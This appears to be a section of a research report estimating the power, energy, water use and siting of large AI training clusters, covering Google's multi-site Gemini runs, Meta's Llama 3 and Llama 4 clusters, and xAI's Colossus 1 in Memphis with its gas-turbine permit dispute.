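All of these are possible, since Google had deployed dozens of TPU v4 pods by 2023. A run the size of GPT-4's would have needed five or six pods and 9 to 10 MW in total. Even with 24 pods, each of the two sites would have drawn less power on average than the GPT-4 cluster's estimated peak.

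The distance between the data centres is also unclear. Google often has several buildings on one campus and may count each as a data centre. If so, it could have trained Gemini Ultra on a single campus.

### How one run can use several sites

Training across sites works because some of the traffic between chips can be infrequent. Google used two ways of dividing the work:

- Model parallelism splits the model itself between chips. Each chip holds only a part, so the chips must exchange intermediate results many times in every training step. Google did this only inside a pod, where the links are fastest.
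- Data parallelism gives each pod a complete copy of the model and a different batch of the training data. At the end of each step the pods combine their gradients, the corrections that each batch suggests for the model's parameters, and all of them apply the same update.

The pods exchange data with each other only once per training step, so the links between them can be much slower than the links within each pod. Google trained Gemini Ultra synchronously, so every pod waited for the others before starting the next step. Google had already trained PaLM across two pods connected by an ordinary data-centre network, and it extended the method to several data centres for Gemini Ultra.

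In a synchronous run, a failure anywhere can hold up every pod, and failures become more frequent as chips are added. To limit these delays, Google kept spare copies of the model's state in the chips' memory and restarted from those instead of from disk. Google says the share of time spent on useful training, which it calls goodput, rose from 85% for the earlier PaLM models to 97% for its largest job. It therefore lost little training time by spreading the run over several data centres.

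A training run's power sets a minimum size for a facility only if the whole run took place there. A run split across several sites needs the same total power, but each site has to supply only its share, which may be as small as one pod, or about 1.7 MW for the TPU v4. Google may therefore have trained Gemini Ultra without any single building large enough for the whole run.

It can also mislead people who count clusters. Pilz and colleagues count each campus separately, so a multi-site run would appear in their data as several smaller systems, if it appeared at all. They say that their coverage of TPUs is limited because Google uses the chips internally and seldom publicises where it puts them. (Google also rents them to customers, as in Oklahoma, but those are a minority.)

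Splitting a training run across sites suits only developers that already have several sites with suitable accelerators and enough network capacity between them. In 2023 Google had both because it had spent years building data centres for search, video and advertising. A developer with one rented cluster would have had to build or rent a second site first, which would have made a split run harder to carry out and perhaps easier for others to notice.

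### Gemini 2.5 and other later runs

The best-documented later example is Google's Gemini 2.5. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google trained the model on several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips each, in multiple data centres. Goodput was 93%, down from 97% for Gemini 1.0, at what the paper describes as a larger scale. The paper also mentions training across "multiple regions", which makes it much less likely that the data centres were neighbouring buildings. It again does not give the number of pods.

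The combined TDP of a TPU v5p pod is about 3.4 times that of a TPU v4 pod, so a v5p pod would need about 5.7 MW if actual power rises in proportion. For a 9,216-chip pod of Ironwood, which Google introduced in 2025, the ratio to a v4 pod is 6.2 and the estimate is about 10.5 MW.

An Ironwood pod is larger, but it also does far more computation. At 40% of its 16-bit peak of 21.3 exaflops, one pod would complete a GPT-4-sized run in about 29 days. A run that drew an estimated 24 MW in 2022 would fit in a single 10 MW installation.

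Splitting training across sites matters more for the largest runs. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading single-site system would need 9 GW by 2030 if past trends continued, more than any existing industrial facility, and they expect companies to train across several locations to get around the limit on power. Epoch AI attributes GPT-4.5's training to one Microsoft site, in Goodyear, Arizona. If OpenAI also used other sites, the estimated 64 to 159 MW for the Goodyear cluster would be only part of the power used for the run.

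## Meta's Llama 3 clusters, 2023 to 2024

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s in a cluster of 24,576. At peak, the whole cluster needed about 39 MW of facility power and the training run about 26 MW. These estimates are more reliable than those for GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra because Meta published the number of chips, the network design and the GPU-hours, though not the location.

### Two clusters with different networks

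Until 2022, Meta used AI mostly to rank posts and recommend videos. It trained models for these tasks on clusters of about 4,000 GPUs, and most jobs used 128 GPUs (Meta, 2025). When its researchers turned to large language models, engineers had to scale jobs to 2,000 and then 4,000 GPUs within a few weeks.

Meta also had the AI Research SuperCluster, with 16,000 A100s, which Meta (2024) says played an important role in developing Llama and Llama 2. Its estimated facility power is about 15 MW, using the same formula as for the GPT-4 cluster (16,000 × 400 W × 2.03 × 1.17).

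In March 2024 Meta announced two larger clusters, each with 24,576 H100s, which it had built in late 2023. Both use Grand Teton, a Meta-designed server with eight H100s and two CPUs. One cluster connects its servers with InfiniBand, a supercomputer network that NVIDIA sells. The other uses RoCE, which copies data directly between servers' memories over Ethernet, the usual data-centre network standard. Meta wanted to compare the two networks at scale. It designed the RoCE cluster to be quick to build and the InfiniBand cluster for maximum bandwidth, according to sysdesign-wiki's *How Meta trains large language models at scale* (2024), a summary of a later Meta post.

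Meta trained the 405B model on the RoCE cluster and the smaller Llama 3 models on InfiniBand. Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the layout of the RoCE cluster. Each rack holds two servers, or 16 H100s. A pod has 192 racks, or 3,072 H100s, which can all exchange data at full speed. The cluster has eight pods, but the links between them can carry only a seventh of the traffic the GPUs could generate at full speed. Meta therefore arranged the training job to keep the heaviest traffic inside servers and pods, much as Google did with its TPU pods. Lockwood, in *Meta's H100 clusters*, counts 3,072 servers in 1,536 racks for each cluster.

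Meta planned to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, which would need about 557 MW by the same formula. The two clusters together account for 14% of those chips.

### Power of the cluster and the run

The table uses Pilz and colleagues' 2024 PUE of 1.12, except in the last row, which applies Epoch AI's method and its peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies.

| | Llama 3 405B run | Whole cluster |
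|---|---|---|
| H100s | 16,384 | 24,576 |
| Chip power | 11.5 MW | 17.2 MW |
| IT power | 23.3 MW | 34.9 MW |
| Facility power | 26.1 MW | 39.1 MW |
| Facility power, Epoch AI's method | 28.6 MW | 42.9 MW |

Two other figures allow a rough check. Meta says it designed the clusters to use all the power available in one data-centre building, which is typically in the low tens of megawatts. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) puts the cluster at 30 MW of IT capacity, 14% below the formula's result. That is about 1,220 W per chip, slightly less than the 1,275 W per chip that NVIDIA's own H100 server can draw, excluding network equipment. Either Meta's servers need less power than NVIDIA's or the 30 MW is a round number that omits some of the load.

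Storage could make the true figure higher. The formula leaves only about 3.6 MW of the cluster's IT power for everything outside the GPU servers. Meta's storage system for the training run had 7,500 servers, more than twice the number of GPU servers. If each drew 500 W, which is a guess, they would use that whole allowance and leave nothing for the switches. It isn't clear whether the storage servers were in the same building or were shared with other clusters.

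A facility power between 34 and 43 MW would fit all of this evidence. This range is much less uncertain than the estimate for the GPT-4 cluster, where even the number of chips was in doubt.

The run used two thirds of the cluster, and Meta doesn't say what the other 8,192 H100s did. If they were running other jobs, the building's power would have overstated the run's by 50%, much as the capacity of the first Osmium building would overstate the GPT-4 cluster's power.

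### Length and energy of the run

The model card that Meta published for the model, under the name Llama 3.1 405B, gives 30.84 million GPU-hours of training and a power of 700 W per GPU. From these:

> duration: 30.84 million GPU-hours ÷ 16,384 GPUs = 1,882 hours, or 78 days
>
> chip energy: 30.84 million GPU-hours × 0.7 kW = 21.6 GWh
>
> facility energy: 21.6 GWh × 2.03 × 1.12 = 49 GWh

The 78-day duration is a minimum, because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists one stage of the run on only 8,192 GPUs, when the facility would have drawn about 13 MW. If a quarter of the GPU-hours came from that stage, the run would have lasted 98 days. Breakdowns could have added more time if Meta did not count them in the GPU-hours.

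The 49 GWh estimate is probably too high, since it assumes that every chip and server drew maximum power throughout the run. If average power was two thirds of the peak, as in the supercomputer benchmarks that Pilz and colleagues used, the run needed about 33 GWh. Either way, training Llama 3 405B took roughly ten times as much energy as training PaLM.

The GPU-hours are also consistent with the size of the run. Meta chose the model's size for a compute budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Over 30.84 million GPU-hours, this is an average of 342 trillion operations per second for each H100, or 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak. Meta reports 38% to 43% utilisation while the job was running and more than 90% of elapsed time spent on useful training, which together imply an average of at least 34% to 39%. This is a better check than any available for GPT-4, because Meta published the utilisation and the GPU-hours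 separately.

Llama 3 405B used 1.8 times as much training compute as estimated for GPT-4, on two thirds as many chips. Facility power was almost the same (26 MW against an estimated 24 MW) because the chips were newer.

The model card doesn't specify what share of the energy Meta counted. It describes the 700 W as adjusted for power usage efficiency, but 700 W is the H100's unadjusted TDP. According to Hugging Face's *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*, Meta left out the rest of the server, the network and the cooling for Llama 2. It probably did the same for Llama 3. The card reports 8,930 tonnes of CO2-equivalent for the 405B model, based on the emissions of the electricity grid and ignoring Meta's renewable energy purchases. If Meta counted only the chips' energy, this implies grid emissions of 0.41 kg per kWh. If it counted 49 GWh, the figure would be 0.18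 kg, which would be an unusually clean grid.

Unlike PaLM's emissions, Llama 3's give no hint of where the model was trained. The two smaller models on the same card also come out at 0.41 to 0.42 kg per kWh, even though Meta trained them on the InfiniBand cluster. Either both clusters drew on similar grids or Meta applied one average to both.

### Why the power draw swings

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that tens of thousands of GPUs could raise or lower their power draw at the same moment, changing the data centre's consumption almost instantly by an amount on the order of tens of megawatts. The paper describes these swings, which strained the limits of the power grid, as an unsolved problem.

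The cause is that all the GPUs in a training job work in step, so they compute at the same time and pause at the same time. A plot of one GPU's power can look like a square wave, with the power jumping between high and low, according to Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*. Besides these short dips, Ontiveros and colleagues list several longer or deeper ones:

- The GPUs pause while they save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which the job can restart.
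- A network problem during an exchange can leave the GPUs idle for up to a few seconds.
- When a run ends and no other job is ready, the load drops and stays low.

A cloud data centre of the same size has a much steadier load because its customers do unrelated things at different times. Suppose each of 16,384 processors varies by 500 W. If they vary independently, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically varies by 500 W times the square root of 16,384, which is 64 kW. If they all vary together, the total varies by 8.2 MW, or 128 times as much. This difference grows with the number of processors, so the problem is worse in larger clusters.

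That arithmetic also suggests that "tens of megawatts" is too high for this run. The run's H100s had a combined TDP of 11.5 MW, so on their own they couldn't have caused a larger swing than that. CPUs, fans and switches would add to it, but many of them keep running while the GPUs wait. A swing of around 10 MW seems more likely, unless the figure refers to the whole cluster or several jobs.

A grid has trouble following even a 10 MW change in load if it happens in a fraction of a second. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, a fossil-fuel power station can change its output by 5 to 50 MW per minute. Over shorter periods, the grid relies on the momentum of its spinning generators, which speed up or slow down slightly as the load changes.

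Breakdowns made the load even more irregular. Meta counted 466 interruptions over 54 days of the run, or one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 419 were unexpected, mostly because of faulty hardware. The run kept its useful time above 90%, so the average interruption can't have taken up more than about 17 minutes. A meter on the building's supply would probably have recorded a sharp fall and recovery eight or nine times a day. This pattern is one of the few traces that would distinguish a training run from ordinary computing, but only Meta and perhaps its electricity supplier could have seen it.

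Operators can hide the pattern with a setting in PyTorch, the software in which most developers write their models, that gives the GPUs dummy calculations so that their power doesn't drop. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the wasted electricity would cost tens of millions of dollars a year at a gigawatt site. Batteries that charge and discharge as the load changes waste less. The Llama 3 researchers call the swings an ongoing challenge and don't mention any remedy, so it's unknown whether Meta used the setting during the run.

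### The building and its cooling

Meta put the Llama 3 cluster in a standard building with four halls. It removed every server that wasn't for AI and installed two pods in each hall, according to ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training* (2025), a summary of a talk by two Meta network engineers. Meta had therefore already been using the building, so watching for land clearing or a new substation would not have revealed the project.

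The site's area is unknown, and so is which state it is in. Meta usually builds five or more identical data centres in one place, so the cluster was probably near several others of the same size. It's unknown whether the InfiniBand cluster was in one of them. If it was, the two clusters together would have needed about 78 MW.

The cluster was air-cooled. A rack of 16 H100s draws about 20 kW, which conventional air cooling can handle. According to sysdesign-wiki, Meta kept air cooling because of data centre constraints. Its traditional buildings still had no pipes for liquid cooling in 2025. When Meta installed 72 of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, which drew about 140 kW in two racks, it had to add four racks of cooling equipment beside them to transfer the heat from liquid to air.

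Meta's researchers noticed that the training run's speed varied by 1% to 2% over the day because the GPUs adjusted their clock speed in the midday heat. This is consistent with a building that cools its servers with outside air, though Meta doesn't describe how the building expels its heat or how much water it uses.

The link between Llama 3's training run and its cluster is well documented by industry standards. Pilz and colleagues found a matching system for about half of the largest training runs, and official confirmation for only a third. Meta confirmed in March 2024 that it was training Llama 3 on the RoCE cluster. Meta's systems are also the best covered in the Pilz dataset, which includes an estimated 43% of the company's computing capacity, compared with 20% of Microsoft's and 10% of Amazon's. But these disclosures describe hardware, and outsiders can't use them to locate the building.

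### The Llama 4 cluster of 129,000 H100s

For Llama 4, Meta repeated the method on a whole campus. It emptied five adjacent production data centres and built one cluster of 129,000 H100s in them in a matter of months. The buildings were serving live workloads at the time, according to Yee Jiun Song, a vice president of engineering at Meta, cited in *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2025). Meta had to move thousands of racks without causing outages that users would notice.

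According to ZenML, four of the buildings hold eight pods each. The fifth holds six, and its remaining hall contains storage and other supporting servers. That makes 38 pods, so if the cluster has 129,000 H100s, each pod has about 3,400, somewhat more than in the Llama 3 cluster. ZenML says only that the cluster has over 100,000 GPUs.

Meta started the Llama 4 training job on 32,000 GPUs and later expanded it to about 100,000. The table uses the same formula for each size, with the 2024 PUE of 1.12.

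| H100s | Chip power | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 (the job at the start) | 22.4 MW | 45.5 MW | 50.9 MW |
| 100,000 (the job after expansion) | 70.0 MW | 142.1 MW | 159.2 MW |
| 129,000 (the whole cluster) | 90.3 MW | 183.3 MW | 205.3 MW |

The result of 205 MW is plausible for the buildings, because dividing it by pods gives about 43 MW for each full building, close to the estimate for the building that held the Llama 3 cluster. Meta also says that one of its campuses has a small fraction of a gigawatt, which is consistent with 205 MW but also with 100 or 300 MW. The run's length and FLOP are unknown, so its energy can't be calculated.

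Some pairs of GPUs are up to 3 km apart, beyond the 2 km reach of medium-priced optical links, so Meta had to run fibre between the buildings and adapt its software to the longer delays. That distance is the only published indication of the campus's size, and a poor one, since the cable may not take the shortest path. The campus's area and location are unknown. Meta hasn't described the cooling, but it was probably the same as for the Llama 3 cluster, since Meta's traditional buildings have no liquid cooling.

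At about 200 MW, the cluster is much larger than the sites Epoch AI expects to have trouble finding. The shells, grid connection and cooling plant were already there for ordinary servers, so the campus was conspicuous before Meta moved the H100s in. Meta probably needed little new equipment outside the buildings because it fitted the cluster to their existing power supply. An observer could have identified five Meta data centres from satellite images and reasonably concluded that they served Facebook and Instagram. Song described the conversion publicly in September 2025, after Meta had finished training Llama 4 on the cluster.

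Song also said that taking working data centres out of service was extremely expensive. Meta did it to save time, but few AI developers own five buildings they could empty. The method is also limited by the power available in existing buildings. For Prometheus, its planned 1 GW cluster, Meta had to add weatherproof tents and rented space nearby because its own buildings in the region did not have enough.

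## xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, 2024 to 2026

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the Grok chatbot, began refitting a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in April 2024 and had 100,000 H100s there by September. Like Meta, it saved time by using an existing building, but Meta's buildings already had enough power for the chips and xAI's did not. By February 2025 the site, now called Colossus 1, needed an estimated 313 to 389 MW of facility power, and the grid supplied no more than 150 MW until late that year. xAI generated the rest with gas turbines, which its neighbours soon noticed.

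### From factory to 230,000 chips

The building stands in an industrial park in southwest Memphis. The appliance maker Electrolux built it with a $97 million state grant. Its neighbours include a steel mill, a wastewater treatment plant and a gas-fired power station of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region's electricity. A 20-inch water main and a 16-inch gas main already served the site, according to the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW, 2025).

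Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reconstructs the stages from satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company statements and regulatory filings.

| Date | Change | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | Work starts with a new road | 0 | 0 MW |
| 11 August 2024 | First chips | 25,000 | 35 MW |
| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | 139 MW |
| 17 February 2025 | 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s | 200,000 | 278 MW |
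| 22 July 2025 | 30,000 B200s added | 276,000 | 340 MW |
| 17 September 2025 | Some chillers removed | 209,000 | 268 MW |
| 7 November 2025 | More grid power expected | 276,000 | 340 MW |

The refit took 131 days from the first roadworks to 100,000 chips. Tom's Hardware reports that xAI set up the computer in 19 days, compared with the four years that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considers usual. The 19 days can only cover installing and starting the servers, so they aren't comparable with the four years, which cover a whole project.

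The count of 200,000 chips rests mainly on Musk's statements. On 17 February 2025 xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs, which doesn't confirm the full number. Two later figures support it. SemiAnalysis counted about 200,000 H100s and H200s plus about 30,000 GB200-generation chips, and Anthropic, which now rents the site, gave a total of over 220,000.

The 30,000 B200s raised the site's computing capacity by 38% but its IT power by only 22%. They need about 820 W per H100-equivalent, compared with 1,390 W for the older chips.

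The September 2025 drop in Epoch AI's estimate probably reflects limited cooling rather than the removal of chips. xAI was replacing its cooling equipment at the time, and a substation it needed for more grid power was unfinished. Epoch AI restored its earlier estimate in November.

Estimates of the hardware cost also roughly agree. Pilz and colleagues put it at $7 billion for 200,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates a total cost of $10.5 billion for the same stage, and attributes about $7.2 billion of that to computing hardware and the rest to the building and power connections. The remaining $3.3 billion may be too high for a refitted factory, because Epoch AI's model uses the same construction cost per megawatt for every site.

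### Two estimates of facility power

The two formulas can be compared directly at the 200,000-chip stage. Each H100 or H200 has a TDP of 700 W, so the chips alone account for 140 MW.

| | Pilz and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chip power | 140 MW | 140 MW |
| IT power | 284 MW | 278 MW |
| PUE or peak PUE | 1.10 | 1.4 |
| Facility power | 313 MW | 389 MW |

As with the hypothetical cluster of 10,000 H100s, the IT figures nearly agree, and almost all of the 76 MW gap comes from the difference in PUE. Neither PUE was measured at Colossus.

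The higher figure is probably closer to the power xAI needed to have available on a hot day, because the site then had air-cooled chillers, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that air cooling tends to require a higher peak PUE than evaporative cooling. But Epoch AI hasn't used a consistent PUE for Colossus. Its estimate of the energy used to train Grok 4 assumed a PUE of 1.2, which would put the facility at about 334 MW.

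Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its dataset of GPU clusters, uses the Pilz formula with 1.82 in place of 2.03, which gives a lower facility power of 280 MW. The factor 1.82 equals the ratio of server power to chip power in a DGX H100, so it seems to cover the servers but not the switches and storage outside them.

Several sources put Colossus at about 300 MW without saying what that figure includes. SemiAnalysis gives it for the site with 230,000 chips, and Anthropic announced in 2026 that it would get more than 300 MW with 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic meant IT power, and a rough calculation supports this. If 300 MW were facility power, a PUE of 1.10 would leave about 273 MW of IT power, or 1,240 W for each of the 220,000 GPUs. That is less than an H100's share of its server's maximum power, even though 30,000 of the chips were B200s, which need more.

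### How xAI made up the shortfall

MLGW and TVA must study any request for 5 MW or more, at the customer's expense, before the customer can connect. xAI asked for 300 MW in two instalments of 150 MW. Both estimates of the site's facility power in February 2025 exceeded the full 300 MW.

Grid power arrived in steps and always lagged behind the installation of chips. The facility power estimates in the table are Epoch AI's IT power figures multiplied by 1.4. Using a PUE of 1.10 instead would lower them by about a fifth.

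| Date | Estimated facility power | Grid supply | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 195 MW | 50 MW | 145 MW |
| February 2025 | 389 MW | about 50 MW | 339 MW |
| May 2025 | 389 MW | 150 MW | 239 MW |
| July 2025 | 476 MW | 150 MW | 326 MW |
| February 2026 | 476 MW | 300 MW | 176 MW |

When the site opened, the old substation could supply 8 MW, according to Tom's Hardware. MLGW raised this to 50 MW over the summer of 2024, which cost $760,000, according to the television station WREG. The first 150 MW needed a new substation and approval from TVA's board, which the board gave in November 2024. Louisville Public Media (2024) reports that TVA required xAI to develop a way to reduce its load during peak consumption. Jeff Lyash, TVA's chief executive, said that TVA had an obligation to serve and could set conditions on service but not refuse it.

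In January 2025, xAI was waiting for the new substation to supply the first 150 MW and was running temporary generators, according to Fortune (2025). An image from 6 March shows the substation almost connected, according to Epoch AI. By 5 May it was supplying 142 MW, and the old substation was supplying 8 MW. MLGW expected to supply the second 150 MW by December through another new substation. Epoch AI's image from February 2026 shows that substation with its cables attached.

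According to MLGW's documents, xAI paid for the substations. In 2024, however, MLGW's chief executive told the city council that a monthly allowance totaling about $24 million would reimburse xAI for the first one, according to WREG. Both accounts could be true if xAI paid first and is recovering the money over time.

Until the substations were ready, xAI relied on trailer-mounted gas turbines. The first arrived in June 2024, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. By spring 2025 there were 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 MW. That is about as much as TVA's gas power plant in Brownsville, Tennessee, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's April 2025 press release *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*.

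The turbine fleet looks oversized for the May 2025 shortfall of 239 MW, but not for the February shortfall of 339 MW, before the new substation was connected. A site with its own generators also needs spares to cover repairs. And xAI had agreed to cut its use of grid power when regional demand was high, so it had reason to want turbines that could power the site almost alone.

Cleanview counts 168 Tesla Megapacks, which are batteries the size of a shipping container, at the site in May 2025 and 119 a year later. It rates the first group at 324 MW and the second at about 120 MW, or roughly 1.9 MW and 1.0 MW per battery. The ratings are probably for different discharge times, so the lower figure doesn't mean that xAI removed nearly two thirds of its battery power. Batteries only store energy, so they could not have covered the shortfall for long. xAI probably used them to absorb the rapid swings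 in load that training causes, which could exceed 100 MW on a cluster this size.

By May 2026 xAI had 300 MW from the grid and 12 turbines of about 16.5 MW each, a total of nearly 500 MW and just enough to meet the estimated demand of 476 MW. That estimate may now be too high because xAI has replaced the chillers with cooling towers, which use less electricity. A separate company, Seven States Power Corporation, is building a 100 MW solar project at the site.

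An estimate from the utility's records alone would have been 150 MW in May 2025, less than half of the site's estimated need. Counting only the turbines would have given 422 MW, and counting both sources would have given 572 MW, well above either estimate of the site's need. The utility, MLGW, says it has no authority over turbines or solar panels on a customer's property.

### The turbine permits

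The Memphis chamber of commerce announced the project at a press conference on 5 June 2024, about six weeks after work began on the road. Local officials had negotiated with xAI in private for months and offered little detail about how it would power the site. Residents then saw turbines arriving. According to *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented the project's opponents, the center asked the Shelby County Health Department for the turbines' permits on 1 August and learned that there were none.

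The health department allowed the turbines to run without permits as long as they were temporary. The newspaper Tri-State Defender reports that xAI operated more than 30 of them under a 364-day rule. The law center argued that the federal Clean Air Act required permits from the start, and that the turbines' combined emissions were large enough to require the stricter permits for major sources of pollution. It was most concerned about nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog.

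In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. On 9 April, the law center released aerial photographs showing 35 turbines. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 were running. The law center then commissioned thermal images, which showed heat coming from more than 30.

The law center was a party to the dispute, so its claims need checking, but the photographs are strong evidence for the number of turbines. The thermal images are good evidence that most were running, although they can't show how much power each produced. Thirty turbines of average size at full output would have supplied about 360 MW, which together with 150 MW from the grid would have exceeded the site's peak demand. Some were therefore probably running at part load, unless the new substation was not yet supplying its full share.

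The law center's timeline also cites a TIME article about a study that used NASA data and found nitrogen dioxide levels 3% higher after xAI arrived, with the worst episodes in late 2024. A change that small is hard to attribute to one site in a city with heavy industry, so it would have been a poor way to discover Colossus and far less informative than the photographs.

On 17 June 2025 the law center, acting for the civil rights organisation NAACP, gave xAI 60 days' notice of a lawsuit. According to the law center's timeline, xAI then removed all the unpermitted turbines. Tri-State Defender reported that the health department approved the permit for 15 turbines on 2 July and required equipment that reduces nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. The law center appealed two weeks later.

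Its appeal failed on 15 December 2025, when the local air pollution control board voted 6 to 1 to dismiss it after a seven-hour hearing. The board found the case moot, meaning a ruling would no longer make any practical difference, and did not decide whether the earlier operation was legal. xAI told WREG that it had decommissioned all the temporary turbines and was running only those covered by the permit. On 9 January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency revised its rules for turbines and stated that even portable ones need permits. This supports the law center's position, but the temporary turbines at Colossus 1 were already gone.

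With the temporary turbines removed, the site had at most about 398 MW in the second half of 2025, made up of 248 MW from the 15 permitted turbines and 150 MW from the grid, apart from what the batteries could supply for short periods. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that would support about 284 MW of IT power, less than the 340 MW that Epoch AI lists for July. Either xAI did not run all its chips at full power that summer, its overhead was lower than Epoch AI assumes, or some temporary turbines stayed longer than the timeline suggests. Epoch AI's figure of 268 MW for September and October is within that limit.

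### Area, cooling and water

The main building has a floor area of 785,000 square feet (about 0.07 square kilometres), according to the architecture firm Gresham Smith. Epoch AI traced the whole site on satellite images and measured 0.39 square kilometres (96 acres), more than five times the building's area. That figure includes the adjacent substations but not infrastructure further away.

| Stage | IT power per sq km of site | Facility power per sq km of site |
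|---|---|---|
| 200,000 chips, February 2025 | 713 MW | 803 to 997 MW |
| 230,000 chips, from July 2025 | 872 MW | 959 to 1,221 MW |

The low end of the facility power range assumes a PUE of 1.10, and the high end assumes a peak PUE of 1.4. The lower figure for 200,000 chips comes from the 313 MW estimate. The site is small for its power because xAI packed the chips into one existing building on a former factory's plot. OpenAI's Abilene campus covers 3.5 square kilometres, nine times as much land. The building's outline was the same at 35 MW and 340 MW, so it gave no indication of how much power the site used. The visible change was in the yard, where xAI put the turbines, cooling equipment and substations.

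xAI first cooled the site with air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI's image from 17 September 2025 shows that xAI had removed some of them and was adding large cooling towers. By 11 February 2026 it had disconnected or removed all the chillers. xAI probably made the change to save electricity, which was what the site lacked.

Colossus 1 needs far more water than Microsoft's Iowa data centres, which used 11.5 million gallons in all of July 2022. Epoch AI uses a national average of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour for data centres. At that rate, 340 MW of IT power running around the clock would take 14.7 million litres, or 3.9 million gallons, a day. The chips won't run at full power all the time, so this is an upper estimate. The national average also may not fit this site.

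MLGW supplies the site with aquifer water through the existing main in the road. Local opponents raised concerns about the site's water demand as well as its pollution. xAI offered to build, at its own expense, a plant to clean treated wastewater for industrial use. In May 2025, MLGW said the plant would produce 13 million gallons a day for xAI, TVA's power station, the steel mill and others, and that the city had sold xAI the land for it. The towers' estimated demand is about 30% of that output. If xAI started the towers before the plant opened, their water would have to come from the main.

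### Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI trained two of its models at Colossus 1, Grok 3 and Grok 4, and has said so publicly. In xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), published on 19 February 2025, the company says it used ten times the compute of previous leading models but gives no number of chips or hours. R&D World reports about 200 million GPU-hours, compared with 31 million for Llama 3 405B. Its stated source is Wikipedia, so the number is weak evidence.

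If Grok 3's training run took 200 million GPU-hours, 100,000 H100s would have needed 2,000 hours, or 83 days. The chips had an IT power of 139 MW and a facility power of about 159 MW by Pilz and colleagues' formula, or 195 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4. The cluster could have delivered about 408 million GPU-hours between September 2024 and the announcement of Grok 3, so the run would have used about half of its capacity. The real share was probably higher, because the facility still wasn't fully online in January 2025, according to Fortune.

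There is a better-explained estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI calculates that its training took 246 million H100-hours, starting from what is known about Grok 3 and assuming how much xAI scaled it up. Epoch AI warns that xAI's statements are often vague and the uncertainty is large. Converting the hours into FLOP requires the average speed of each chip:

> at Meta's rate for Llama 3: 246 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 342 trillion per second = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP
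>
> at the rate Patel and Nishball assumed for a 100,000-H100 cluster: about 6.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Both rates are about 35% of the chip's peak, but Meta's is based on the 16-bit peak and the other on the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high. xAI hasn't said which number format it used. On these figures, Grok 4 took roughly 14 to 28 times the computation estimated for GPT-4.

Much of the compute for Grok 4 went into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and is trained to repeat what led to correct ones. xAI says in *Grok 4* (2025) that it ran this stage on its 200,000-GPU cluster at a scale usually reserved for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Because the chips spend part of their time generating attempts, their average speed may differ from Meta's, so the FLOP estimate is less certain than the chip-hours.

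Musk claimed that xAI had increased training tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4, according to R&D World. The second increase can't refer to total training compute. Ten times the reported figure for Grok 3 would be 2 billion GPU-hours, and 200,000 chips could deliver only 672 million in the 140 days between the Grok 3 and Grok 4 announcements. It makes sense if it refers to reinforcement learning alone, where xAI says it used over ten times more compute than before.

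Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours would have occupied all 200,000 chips for 51 days, or about 102,500 chips, half the site, for 100 days. Either share is much larger than the tenth of a leading company's system that the largest runs typically needed. The Grok 4 count may also include pretraining already done for Grok 3. Sites also run experiments, and Epoch AI reports that AI companies use many times more compute on those than on final runs.

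Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's energy use is 310 GWh:

> 246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 = about 310 GWh

The last factor is the ratio of average to peak power. Applying the same factor to Llama 3 would give an estimate of 37 GWh, so Grok 4 used about eight times as much. Epoch AI also estimates a cost of $490 million and emissions of about 150,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, assuming that gas generated all the electricity. The grid supplied some of it, so the emissions could differ.

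Epoch AI's estimate that training Grok 4 used 750 million litres of water is probably too high. About three quarters of that figure comes from applying the average water use of data centres to all 310 GWh. But when xAI trained Grok 4, Colossus still had air-cooled chillers, which use little or no water. A run of the same size cooled by cooling towers would come much closer to the estimate.

### Anthropic's lease

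On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1. xAI had by then become part of SpaceX, under the name SpaceXAI. Anthropic expected access within the month, and Epoch AI assumes it was using the site from 1 June.

SpaceX disclosed the price in the S-1 it filed before selling shares to the public. According to Cleanview, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026, and either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The filing covers capacity at both Colossus 1 and the larger Colossus 2 nearby, so the fee can't be used to value Colossus 1 alone. A year at the full rate would come to $15 billion, more than the $12.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates xAI spent on all of Colossus 1.

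Anthropic has not said which models it trains at Colossus 1, or whether it uses the chips mainly for training or for answering users' requests. The satellite images don't help, since Epoch AI found no major change between February and June 2026 except solar panels beside the building.

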